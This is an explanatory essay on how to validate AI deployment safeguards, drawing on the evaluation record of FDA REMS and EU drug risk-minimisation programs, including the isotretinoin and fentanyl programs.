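# What validating an AI safeguard should mean, in light of how drug safety programs were evaluated

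## What does a conditional release promise, and how did drug regulators come to use one?

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a useful but dangerous product from causing a particular harm. When a ban would waste the product's benefit and unrestricted sale would allow the harm, a company or regulator can release the product on the condition that a stated safeguard goes with it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the legal power to do this for medicines since 2008 through the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program it can require for a drug beyond the ordinary label. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began making similar promises in 2023. In both fields the promise is easy to state, but it is much harder to show that the safeguard does what the release depends on.

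### The promise in AI

A conditional deployment commitment is a promise to release an AI system with a given dangerous capability only if stated safeguards are in place. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer must not release the model until consumers cannot easily get that help from it, even if this delays the release. The example comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

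The idea took shape a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published a full early statement of it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states in advance how much capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing. The phrase "if-then" commitments appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024. They urged the major AI companies to lay out such commitments promptly, as a bridge until regulation was complete, and wanted outsiders to scrutinize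 them. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, most likely that one.

By September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to the safeguards the developer will apply. Sixteen companies had announced plans to have similar frameworks by early 2025. In the same announcement they promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a preset threshold. Karnofsky, who reports this, discloses a conflict of interest in the essay through marriage to the president of Anthropic, which brings a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

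Keeping such a promise requires judging whether the model has the dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky discusses four ways of testing for the capability, from a full experiment with novices down to simple question-and-answer tests, but spends far less space on the safeguards. Karnofsky proposes that they should make a determined person reliably fail to get the help, and that they should be checked by red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat them. Karnofsky lists how to tell whether safeguards are sufficient among the field's "huge open questions".

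Medicine has faced that question for longer. Bengio and colleagues name pharmaceuticals first among the industries in which society requires government oversight and uses it effectively to reduce risks. At least for conditional release, the claim of effectiveness can be checked, because the drug programs left records of their goals, deadlines and verdicts.

### Four kinds of evidence

The acne drug isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, can cause severe birth defects if a patient takes it during pregnancy, so the FDA allows its sale only under a safety program. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, describes the program's main parts. Prescribers and pharmacies need special certification, patients need evidence of safe-use conditions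 (a negative pregnancy test for those who can become pregnant), and the manufacturers keep a registry of pregnancies. The question of whether this program works could mean any of four things.

*Implementation evidence* shows that a safeguard exists and that people carried it out as described. For isotretinoin, it would include the number of certified pharmacies and audit records showing that pharmacists checked the paperwork before dispensing the capsules. A program can have all of this evidence without reducing pregnancies.

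*Proxy evidence* is a measurement made outside real use from which someone infers how the safeguard performs in real use. The usual example is a survey that tests whether patients know that the drug harms a fetus and that they should use contraception. Patients who answer every question correctly may still not use contraception.

*Field evidence* is evidence of what happens in real use, such as how many patients obtained the drug without a valid test or became pregnant during treatment. These numbers are harder to collect because they depend on doctors, pharmacists and patients who do not work for the manufacturer and may not report.

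*Outcome evidence* is evidence that harm is lower than it would have been without the safeguard. It requires both the pregnancy count and a believable estimate of what that count would have been under an ordinary label.

Field evidence needs a baseline before it can serve as outcome evidence. Suppose that the registry recorded 100 pregnancies in a year. If 1,000 would have occurred without the program, the program prevented 90% of them. If 100 would have occurred anyway, it prevented none, and everyone went through the certification and testing for no benefit. The registry alone cannot distinguish these cases. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, when an FDA advisory committee discussed isotretinoin in December 2011, agency and industry representatives had no baseline data on how doctors and patients used the drug before the program, and no way to account for changes in use that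 had other causes. In its *Background Materials REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting*, the FDA asked for advice on the related problem of separating a program's effect from that of media coverage and advisory committee meetings on the same drug.

The other kinds of evidence remain useful even with outcome evidence. If pregnancies do not fall, the manufacturer needs implementation evidence to find out whether pharmacies skipped the checks or the checks do not help even when done properly, because the two problems have different remedies.

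The same four kinds of evidence apply to an AI filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Records that the filter ran on all traffic are implementation evidence. Red-teaming before release is proxy evidence, however skilled the red team, because its members are standing in for real attackers. The dangerous requests that the filter misses after public release are field evidence. Outcome evidence would have to show that fewer people got dangerous help, or did harm with it, than if the developer had released the model without the filter.

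The FDA's own terms draw fewer distinctions. BioCentury's *FDA guidance details how to develop REMS assessment plans* (2019) reports that the agency's 2019 draft guidance recommended that companies track both process indicators, such as the number of enrolled patients or certified doctors, and outcome measures. *Assessing the effectiveness of REMS*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, lists possible data sources, including surveys, drug utilization data, adverse event reports and epidemiological studies. An outcome measure in the FDA's sense can be a simple count of harmful exposures, which is still field evidence if it has no comparison.

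How much of this evidence a company must provide depends on what it promised. A developer that promises to run a filter can show it has kept that promise with implementation evidence alone. METR's example was a much stronger promise. If a model could help with bioweapons, its developer would have to ensure, with very high reliability, that no user inside or outside the company could get that help, or not deploy the model. A list of installed measures cannot show that a developer has kept this promise, because the promise is about the result.

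### From voluntary plans to a statute

No drug is free of risk, and the FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its harms for the intended patients and use. For most drugs, the agency relies on the label to keep that balance. The FDA's *Development and Use of Risk Minimization Action Plans* (2005) set out a voluntary scheme for the few that needed more. A risk minimization action plan, or RiskMAP, was a safety program with specific goals for reducing a drug's known risks while preserving its benefits. A manufacturer could educate doctors and patients, use reminder systems such as special forms, or make access to the drug depend on following safety steps.

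The FDA recommended that manufacturers state the goals in absolute terms, such as "fetal exposures to Z drug should not occur". It regarded such a goal as an ideal that no program might fully achieve, and asked for measurable objectives beneath it. If the goal was that no patient should take two particular drugs together, an objective might be to lower the rate at which doctors prescribed both. Because every real program falls short of the ideal, somebody still has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. An objective to "lower" a rate does not settle that unless it includes a number.

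RiskMAPs also had no legal force of their own. The FDA described them in a guidance document, where it explained that "should" meant a suggestion.

By then, the Vioxx case had exposed the weakness of the wider drug safety system. Merck withdrew the painkiller in September 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA had approved it in 1999, millions of people had taken it, and researchers linked it to many deaths. Later in 2004 the agency announced a five-step plan, summarized in Psychiatric News' *FDA Formulates Drug Safety Plan*, which included publishing the risk guidances and an outside study of the drug safety system by the Institute of Medicine. But the agency still had few ways to make a manufacturer act once a drug was on the market, short of withdrawing the drug.

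Congress changed this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on September 27, 2007. From March 25, 2008, the FDA could require a safety program and penalize a manufacturer that did not run it. A passage quoted in RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a professional handbook, describes the effect as a move from a binary choice, on the market or off it, to "more tiered, nuanced controls". The FDA also converted older programs to REMS, including isotretinoin's restrictions, which had been fully in place under a RiskMAP since 2006.

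### What a program can contain

The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section allows the FDA to require a REMS when it determines that one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Before approval, the FDA must consider the likely number of users, the seriousness of the disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment, the seriousness of the known or potential harms, how common those harms are without the drug, and whether the active ingredient is new. After approval, it can require a REMS based on new safety information, and the manufacturer then normally has 120 days to propose a program. The legal definition of new safety information includes new findings about the effectiveness of an existing REMS, so evidence that a safeguard is failing counts as evidence about the drug's safety.

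The FDA sorts programs into three types by their strictest component. The lightest is a medication guide, a paper handout given to patients with the drug. The smoking-cessation drug Chantix had one to warn of agitation, depression and suicidal thoughts. The next strictest is a communication plan, under which the manufacturer writes to health care providers or informs them through professional societies. The antibiotic Vibativ had one because of the danger to pregnancies. Both types only inform people, so a doctor can ignore the information and still prescribe the drug.

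The strictest type contains elements to assure safe use (ETASU), which put conditions on who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. The FDA can choose among six:

- prescribers have particular training or experience, or hold a special certification;
- pharmacies and others who dispense the drug hold a special certification;
- patients receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals;
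- patients receive it only with documentation of safe-use conditions, such as a laboratory test result;
- each patient undergoes monitoring;
- each patient joins a registry.

Programs can combine these with one another and with the lighter components. The controlled-release opioid OxyContin and the diabetes drug Avandia both had ETASU programs at the end of 2011.

At first, most REMS only required a leaflet for patients, and few restricted access to the drug. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 199 REMS approved by the end of 2011, of which 119 had only a medication guide, 48 had a communication plan as their strictest part, and 32 had ETASU. In November 2011 the FDA explained when a medication guide could stand on its own without a REMS, and by the end of that year it had released 92 of the guide-only programs from the REMS requirement. By late 2014 about 75 programs remained, and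 39 of them, or about half, restricted access through ETASU, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA perspective for physicians.

The legal test for ETASU is also much stricter than the general one. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must find that the drug is effective but carries a risk so serious that the drug "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless," the program includes these elements. If the FDA originally approved the drug without them, it must also find that the lighter components are not enough.

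This test is the closest thing in drug law to a conditional deployment commitment. When the FDA imposes ETASU, it puts on record that the drug should not be on the market without these restrictions. The approval therefore depends on the restrictions working. If nobody can tell whether they work, the drug stays on sale without anyone knowing whether the condition for selling it is met.

### Who does what

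A program begins when the FDA writes to tell the manufacturer that the drug needs a REMS and which components the REMS must have. The manufacturer drafts the program, negotiates it with the FDA, and runs it once the FDA approves it. If they disagree about particular elements, the manufacturer can usually take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and health care practitioners that excludes FDA staff who reviewed the drug. The manufacturer cannot use this process to contest the decision to require a REMS.

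The company bears the legal duty, but whether the program works depends mostly on the prescribers, pharmacists and patients who carry out the safety steps. For requirements that involve certified dispensers, restricted settings or documentation, the FDA can therefore include an implementation system, under which the manufacturer takes reasonable steps to monitor the others and improve their compliance. The manufacturer might audit hospitals, for example, or keep a database of certified pharmacies. Manufacturers and health care providers told the FDA in 2010 that data on other parties' compliance were hard to collect, partly because of patient confidentiality.

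The manufacturer also evaluates the program, in periodic reports to the FDA called REMS assessments, which cover whether the program is meeting its goals. By default, the reports are due by 18 months and by three years after approval, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for them more often, and commonly does. In an FDA review of 26 programs that had been running for at least seven years and were still active in September 2022, 17 had to report annually. After three years, the FDA can end the reports if it determines that the manufacturer has adequately identified and assessed the drug's serious risks and is adequately managing them. This timetable does not apply to makers of generic drugs.

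A team from several FDA offices reviews each assessment, judging whether the report is complete, whether the program is meeting its goals and what deficiencies might weaken it. The law requires the agency to do this promptly, which FDA officials took to mean within 60 days unless they were discussing changes to the program with the manufacturer. It does not require the agency to gather its own evidence on each program. The FDA can therefore reach an independent verdict while relying largely on the manufacturer's evidence.

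Congress also limited the restrictions the FDA can impose, because a restriction that protects one patient can keep another from treatment. ETASU must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden access, particularly for people with life-threatening diseases, people in rural or underserved areas and, since 2018, people with functional limitations. As far as practicable, they must also fit existing drug distribution systems and match the elements the FDA requires for similar risks. Within 30 days of imposing an element, the FDA must publish an explanation of how the element will reduce the risk, before there is any evidence that it does.

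The 2007 law also required the FDA itself to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug each year, through an advisory committee. It had to assess whether they assured safe use, whether they unduly burdened patients and whether they kept the burden on the health care system as low as practicable. The isotretinoin meeting of December 2011 was the first evaluation to meet this requirement. In December 2016 Congress replaced "at least annually" with "periodically", so older descriptions of a yearly requirement are out of date.

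### The part the FDA could not enforce

If a manufacturer violates its REMS, the FDA can deem the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship in interstate commerce. The agency can also seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, rising to $10 million if the violations continue. These penalties apply if the manufacturer fails to run the program or fails to submit assessments on time with the content the statute requires.

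They did not cover the evidence that the FDA asked for. With each approval letter the agency sends an assessment plan, worked out with the manufacturer, that lists the information needed for a valid judgment of whether the program is meeting its goals. The plan might call for the number of patients in a registry, or for a study of whether patients understand the risk. In its 2013 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General labeled the REMS enforceable and the assessment plan unenforceable. Since July 2012 the statute has required every assessment to address, for each goal, how far the program is meeting it or whether the goal needs changing, but it does not specify the data. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the law with a timely report that addressed each goal but left out the survey or the dispensing figures that the FDA needed to check its claims.

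The FDA could therefore punish a company for failing to run a safeguard but not for failing to collect the requested data on whether the safeguard worked. This gap mattered in practice, because nearly half of the assessments the inspector general examined lacked something requested in the plan.

However, a REMS can include registries, patient monitoring and documentation, which become enforceable when the FDA writes them into the program. The agency can also demand an additional assessment or require the manufacturer to propose changes to the program. But it lacked a direct way to insist on the particular study or figure that would answer the question, especially when running the program would not produce that evidence. The clearest example is a comparison with what would have happened without the program.

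The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek legislative authority to enforce assessment plans. The agency agreed to consider the advice if an opportunity for legislative changes arose, but neither accepted nor rejected it. Congress has amended the REMS section six times since the review appeared, most recently in December 2022. The amendment history in the U.S. Code, current to 2026, shows changes concerning packaging, generic drugs, emergency waivers and other matters, but none that makes an assessment plan binding.

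The FDA has worked on the problem through guidance instead. FDA's *REMS Assessment* (2019) explains how to develop an assessment plan, which the agency wants companies to do while they design the program and can still arrange to collect the data. For fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the agency committed to building assessment planning into program design. FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) presents a diagram for this purpose, which traces the causal path from each step people take to the program's intended result. Neither document creates a duty, and the 2019 guidance was still a draft in May 2026, marked "Not for implementation".

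## How many drug safety programs were shown to work?

Very few drug safety programs were shown to work. In its 2013 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General counted 49 programs that the FDA had judged, or tried to judge, against their goals. FDA reviewers had found that 7 of them were meeting all their goals, and only one of those was an ETASU program, the strictest type. The other 42 did not necessarily fail to protect patients, and the FDA reached no verdict on half of them.

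### The 2013 count

The inspector general's staff started with the 199 REMS that the FDA approved between March 2008 and December 2011. The FDA had already lifted the requirement for 100 of them, and others had not reached their first deadline, which left 57 programs with at least one assessment due. The FDA had not finished its review for eight of these. Of the remaining 49, 11 had only a medication guide, 19 had a communication plan as their strictest part, and 19 had ETASU.

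The staff checked whether each manufacturer's latest report contained everything the FDA had asked for, but they did not independently check whether the programs were meeting their goals. For that, they sorted FDA reviewers' memos by the reviewers' conclusions. The results are therefore a count of the FDA's judgments, which the agency based largely on the manufacturers' own data.

| FDA reviewers' conclusion | Medication guide only | Communication plan | ETASU | All programs |
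|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Did not meet all goals | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Could not tell | 4 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| No determination | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 19 | 49 |

Leaflet-only programs did best, but this is weak evidence that leaflets protect patients better than restrictions do. A program had to meet all its goals to count as a success, and a leaflet program may only have to inform patients, while an ETASU program may also have to prevent something, such as fetal exposure to the drug.

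### Why reviewers could not tell

Missing information was the most common reason, affecting 8 of the 17 undetermined programs. One program was supposed to inform patients of a drug's risks, but the manufacturer's report included nothing on whether patients understood them. Reviewers distrusted the surveys in five cases, usually because the samples were too small or the survey fell short of FDA standards. Two of those five reports also lacked information. Another three assessments came too early, two because they were due only six months after approval and one because the drug's launch was delayed. The memos gave no reason for the remaining three.

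Survey problems went well beyond those five programs. The FDA had asked for a survey of patients' or health care providers' knowledge in all 49 cases, and 40 manufacturers supplied one. In a June 2012 white paper, the agency listed weaknesses in some of these surveys. The samples could be too small or unlike the people who used the drug, manufacturers often questioned whoever was easiest to reach, and there was no objective standard for how much knowledge was enough. The FDA's assessment plans did not state the sample size it needed, so a manufacturer could run the requested survey and learn afterwards that its sample was too small.

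Of the 49 reports, 23 lacked something that the assessment plan requested, including 10 of the 19 reports on ETASU programs. One manufacturer left out how many pharmacies had lost their authorization for breaking the program's rules, and how the amount of drug shipped compared with patients' orders. Both figures would have been field evidence of whether the drug was escaping the program's controls. In just 6 of the 23 cases, the FDA's reviewers recommended telling the manufacturer that its report was incomplete.

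The FDA had the power to punish only a minority of these omissions. Seven of the 19 ETASU reports did not evaluate how far the elements were meeting the goal of the drug's program, which the statute required at the time. Ten of the 49 reports were 3 to 70 days late. The inspector general found that the FDA had taken no enforcement action over assessments since the overall program began in 2008.

Known problems also tended to persist. Fourteen programs had an earlier assessment that the staff could compare with the latest one. FDA reviewers had identified 22 deficiencies in 11 of the earlier assessments, and 19 of the 22 appeared again in the next. The deficiencies included patients not receiving the medication guides and health care providers not following the program. Slow reviews may have contributed, but they can hardly explain why so many deficiencies recurred. The FDA missed its 60-day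 target in 28 of the 29 cases to which the target applied, but the median review took 69 days, only nine days longer than the target.

By the end of 2011, the FDA itself had completed the formal evaluation Congress required for only 1 of the 32 ETASU programs, the one for isotretinoin. It said it had been busy setting up the programs, and that a program has to run for some time before anyone can evaluate it properly.

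### Unproven and ineffective

Of the 49 programs in the 2013 count, 7 were judged successful, 21 were judged to have fallen short, and 21 had no verdict. The 21 unfavorable verdicts rested mostly on what people knew. Reviewers cited poor awareness of the risks among patients in 14 of these programs and among prescribers in 12. This proxy evidence shows that the educational part of a program was failing, but not that patients were coming to harm. If a drug can damage the liver and pharmacists may dispense it only after a blood test, patients who could not name the risk in a survey might still be safe because of the test.

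The FDA also set goals in a way that made failure more likely. If the goal is that no fetus should ever be exposed to a drug, a program misses it after one exposed pregnancy, even if it prevented hundreds of others. Conversely, a program can meet its goal of informing patients without changing what they do. None of the verdicts in the 2013 count shows whether a program reduced harm.

Showing that a safeguard is ineffective takes much the same evidence as showing that it works. It requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard, precisely enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. A study that is too small will often find no difference even when the safeguard works.

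A randomized trial has tested one part of one program, the agreement form that patients must review and sign under mifepristone's REMS before a medication abortion. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes the trial, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, which compared patients who signed the form before taking a knowledge survey with patients who took the survey first. The two groups were equally knowledgeable about medication abortion. Because the trial had a comparison group, this is evidence that the form taught patients little they didn't already know. The trial did not test whether the rest of the program does any good.

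More often, the FDA has been unable to conclude whether a program worked. *Opioid REMS* (The Pink Sheet, 2016) reports that when the agency reviewed the program for long-acting opioids, it found little evidence that safety outcomes had changed, but the program had not been shown to be ineffective either.

The 2013 figures therefore establish only that many programs were failing to educate people and that almost none had been shown to reduce harm. They don't establish that any program failed to reduce harm. The lack of evidence is still a serious problem for the ETASU programs, whose drugs are on sale only because of the restrictions.

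### What the inspector general recommended

A regulator should respond differently to a failing program than to an unproven one, and the inspector general gave the FDA separate advice for each. If a program was missing its goals, the FDA should work out changes with the manufacturer and consider taking the drug off the market if repeated changes did not help. If the FDA could not tell whether a program was meeting its goals, it should get the missing information immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled report.

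Most of the other advice was about producing better evidence. The FDA should develop reliable ways to test the components of a program and depend less on surveys. It should write the required sample sizes into its assessment plans and seek the power to enforce those plans. It should also tell manufacturers when their reports are incomplete, review the reports faster and carry out the yearly ETASU evaluation.

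The FDA agreed to everything except the request for enforcement power. It said that measuring the impact of these programs would always be difficult. On the yearly evaluations, it replied that it had lacked experience and enough data. It promised guidance on how to write goals and measure whether a program was meeting them.

Some of the follow-up took more than a decade. An internal FDA procedure that took effect in March 2024 sets out how staff should notify manufacturers whose reports are late, lack required information or need more time for a verdict. In March 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on timely reviews and enforcement power as implemented. The enforcement recommendation was only that the FDA seek the power, though, and Congress has not made the assessment plans binding.

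### Later counts

A review published in 2017 examined 42 ETASU programs that the FDA had issued or modified between December 2011 and August 2015. The reviewers searched the FDA's website and the medical literature for evidence that the programs had improved safety, and found no such data from the FDA. They acknowledged that the agency or the manufacturers might have unpublished results, so the lack of public evidence does not show that the programs had no effect.

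The few published studies of individual programs that they found had mixed results. One found that patients on bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, were not getting the monthly liver tests that the program required. Another found that pharmacists and doctors did not sufficiently understand a risk of the epilepsy drug retigabine. A more favorable study, by the maker of the cancer drug lenalidomide, examined a safety program that predated REMS. The company received no reports of pregnancies and concluded that the program prevented fetal exposure. But the drug is mainly used against multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors rarely diagnose in women of childbearing age. Few pregnancies would have been likely even without a program, so their absence is weak evidence that the program worked.

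The FDA's own, more recent figures come from a 2023 poster, *Have REMS Programs Reached Stable State 7 Years Post-Approval*, which covers the 26 programs that were at least seven years old and still active in September 2022. In the latest reviews, 9 were meeting their goals, 4 were partially meeting them, 4 were not meeting them, and the FDA could not determine the result for the other 9.

In this group, 35% of programs met their goals, compared with 14% in the 2013 count, but the two groups are not really comparable. The later one contains only old programs that the FDA had kept in force, not those it had ended because they were no longer necessary or for other reasons. The poster's categories also included partial success, which the inspector general's did not.

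In both counts, the FDA could not reach a verdict on 35% of the programs. In 2011, a few manufacturers could say it was too early to tell, but that doesn't explain the lack of a verdict on a program that has been running for seven years. The FDA attributed the undetermined verdicts to a lack of data at the time of the report. Five of the nine undetermined programs had been meeting their goals at the previous review, so a program can lose a favorable verdict without any sign that it has got worse.

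Half of the 26 programs also had major changes after their seventh year, including 4 of the 9 that were meeting their goals. Some change is to be expected, since the health care system around a program changes too. But these changes make evaluation harder, because evidence about an earlier version of a safeguard may not apply to the current one.

Neither count covers most of the programs the FDA has created. An agency official put the total at 312, of which 67 were still active, at an event described in RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024).

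### What the plans ask manufacturers to measure

Even a complete report would not always have shown whether a program worked. In *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (2020), Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, who all had FDA affiliations, examined the assessment plans for 18 ETASU programs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. They sorted the 540 measures in the plans by what each was meant to assess.

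Most of the measures (315, or 58%) concerned implementation and operations. One example from Toyserkani and colleagues is the date the program's website went live. About a fifth concerned outreach, such as how many pharmacies had enrolled, and 13% concerned knowledge and safe behavior. A typical plan contained 31 measures, but only 30 measures across all the plans, or about 5%, concerned health outcomes.

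Counting measures has its limits, since one good outcome study may be more informative than thirty operational figures. Some operational measures are also more useful than the label suggests. For example, the number of prescriptions from doctors without the required certification is evidence of whether the restriction holds in practice.

In 2021, the researchers widened the analysis to 23 programs and 674 measures by adding programs that several manufacturers share. The balance hardly changed, and only 12 of the 23 plans included any measure of health outcomes. This may be because the FDA looks for harms through its ordinary monitoring of side effects and uses the assessments to check how the program is running. That could work, but someone would have to combine the two sets of data and estimate how many injuries would have occurred without the program.

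### The European record

European regulators have a similar system and have had similar trouble. The European Medicines Agency can require "additional risk minimisation measures" for a drug, usually educational materials and occasionally restrictions on access. Manufacturers study whether the measures work, and the agency's safety committee assesses the studies.

*Review of Studies Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures* (Grupstra, Goedecke and colleagues, 2023) covers 93 of these studies that the committee assessed between 2016 and 2021. Nearly 40% reached no conclusion about effectiveness. Of those that did, 82% found the measures effective. Overall, about half of the 93 studies had a favorable result and about one in ten had an unfavorable one.

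The favorable share is much higher than in the 2013 American count, but it does not show that European safeguards work better. In the American count, a program had to meet every goal, while a European study might test only one aspect of a measure. Most of the 93 studies set out to assess the awareness, knowledge and behavior of health care professionals, so a measure could be rated "effective" because doctors had read and understood a brochure.

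The standard for success was often loose as well. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) covered 19 European studies that used 42 indicators of effectiveness. Half of the indicators were successful according to the study reports, including a test of knowledge among 32 Danish general practitioners. But most of the studies had not set a threshold for success in advance, so a company could decide that a result was good enough after seeing it.

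Vora and colleagues also had no category for failure. If an indicator missed a threshold that the study had set beforehand, they classed it as inconclusive, along with indicators that had insufficient evidence. The seven inconclusive indicators in their review could therefore include some measures that did not work, which readers may mistake for unproven ones. The American count has the opposite problem, because readers may mistake unproven programs for failures.

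*Limitations Reported in Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures in the EU* (Grupstra, Goedecke and Gardarsdottir, 2024) helps explain why so many studies end without an answer. It covers the limitations reported for 64 studies, 25 of which were inconclusive. Surveys often had problems, such as respondents who differed from the people who did not reply. But the inconclusive studies stood out more for problems with existing records, in which important data were missing or misclassified. A company could find many of these gaps before starting a study, and Grupstra and colleagues recommend checking whether a database can answer the question before relying on it.

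Many evaluations never reach a conclusion, or reach one late. *Duration of Effectiveness Evaluation of Additional Risk Minimisation Measures* (Essink, Zomerdijk et al., 2023) identified 134 medicines that the EU authorized with additional safety measures between July 2012 and December 2021. EU law required companies to evaluate these measures, but only 63 of the medicines (47%) had a dedicated study planned at authorization. For the rest, the plan was to rely on routine monitoring, such as reports of side effects.

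Medicines with a planned study had about a one in five chance of a completed evaluation within five years. At five years, European regulators decide whether to renew a drug's authorization, based on whether its benefits still outweigh its risks. Of the 42 studies that should have been finished by April 2022, 34 were more than three months late. Only 20 of the 77 planned studies were designed to measure safety outcomes such as injuries or medication errors.

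Postmarket studies in general are often late. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many studies ordered by the FDA are behind schedule or overdue. Some delays have practical causes, such as a late drug launch or too few doctors agreeing to take part. Essink and colleagues also point to the companies' incentives. A company whose drug is already on sale has little to gain financially from finishing a study of its safeguards, and the result might count against the drug.

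## Why did the fentanyl and opioid programs stay unproven for years?

The FDA approved a safety program for fast-acting fentanyl in 2011 and another for long-acting opioids in 2012. After five years of regular reports, it had concluded that the fentanyl program was not meeting its goal, and it still could not tell whether the opioid program had prevented any harm. The early reports on both programs were timely and complete. The delay arose because the reports mostly covered what the companies had done and what doctors knew, while the FDA needed to know who was getting the drugs and what happened to those people.

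### Why tolerance matters

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) products are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. They are approved for breakthrough cancer pain, a sudden flare of pain in a patient whose regular medicine otherwise controls it. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times more powerful than morphine, and a normal dose of these products is a few hundred millionths of a gram.

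Opioids slow breathing, and an overdose kills mainly by stopping it. People who take opioids around the clock develop tolerance, which makes them less sensitive to this effect. The program counted patients as tolerant if they had taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer. In patients who are not tolerant, a TIRF drug can cause life-threatening breathing problems at any dose. A prescriber who doesn't check for tolerance may therefore kill a patient even if the pharmacy fills the prescription correctly.

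The FDA already knew that milder safeguards had not kept these drugs from patients who should not have taken them. According to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2018), the lozenge Actiq went on sale in 1998 and the tablet Fentora in 2006, both with risk programs that relied heavily on education. By 2008 there were reports of deaths among patients taking Fentora for migraine or back pain, and a growing number of patients who were not opioid-tolerant were receiving it. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 3 against extending Fentora to patients without cancer and asked for a program that would register doctors and patients.

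The class-wide program that the FDA approved in December 2011 was much stricter. Prescribers and pharmacies had to complete training and enroll, then do both again every two years. Distributors could ship only to certified pharmacies, and patients had to sign an agreement with their prescriber. The program was meant to reduce misuse, addiction, overdose and serious medication errors, partly by limiting the drugs to appropriate, opioid-tolerant patients.

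However, the FDA soon loosened the agreement's tolerance requirement. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues found the change in 4,877 pages obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported it in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (JAMA, February 2019). Manufacturers and some enrolled doctors had complained that the requirement restricted clinical judgment. The original form had the doctor declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant." The new version had the doctor declare an understanding of which patients count as tolerant, so a doctor could sign it truthfully without checking the patient.

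### High scores and the wrong patients

Most of the early evidence came from surveys. The FDA and the manufacturers agreed that 65% correct answers on each key message would show adequate understanding. The most important message was that non-tolerant patients must not take the drugs. A year into the program, 87% of prescribers knew this, and after five years 92% did. Pharmacists and patients had similar scores.

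The manufacturers stopped each survey after about 300 responses. Over the five years, only about 6% of the prescribers they contacted answered before the survey closed, and nobody compared those who answered with those who didn't. Even without these weaknesses, the surveys could not have shown whether prescribers acted on what they knew.

In the 24-month survey, 39% of prescribers said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Such off-label use, meaning use outside the approved purpose, is legal, but the program's training advised against it. The FDA's reviewers could not tell whether these doctors were unaware of the approved use or were disregarding it. In August 2014 the agency asked for a follow-up question about their reasons, but the next report did not include it, and the FDA had to ask again. The answers arrived in December 2015. Doctors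 mostly said the drugs were effective, acted fast, or were needed because other medicines had failed. More training about the label was unlikely to change the minds of doctors who already knew it and disagreed.

The FDA at first had no usable data on tolerance, because the manufacturers had submitted reports of side effects, which do not record whether the patient was tolerant. In August 2015 the agency asked for an analysis of insurance claims, which list the opioids that each patient obtained before the first TIRF prescription. According to Rollman and colleagues, 12,916 of the 25,322 patients in that analysis, or 51%, were not tolerant. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), which reviewed both opioid programs, gives 42% for the same annual report. A more detailed analysis for the 60-month report put the figure between 35% and 55%,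 depending on the product.

These figures are inexact because claims can miss opioids that a patient obtained outside the insurance plan, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But the error would have to be enormous for the program to be working as intended. In December 2017, six years after approving the program, the FDA concluded that it was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

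The manufacturers also had a plan for penalizing doctors who broke the rules, with measures ranging from warnings to removal from the program. Prescribing a TIRF drug to a non-tolerant patient counted as a violation. Yet from the 24-month report onward, the manufacturers said they had no reports of this, and Rollman and colleagues found no report of a prescriber being removed for inappropriate prescribing. The manufacturers looked for violations in call-center reports, program records and similar sources, which would rarely reveal a patient's earlier prescriptions, whereas their claims analysis had turned up thousands of possible cases.

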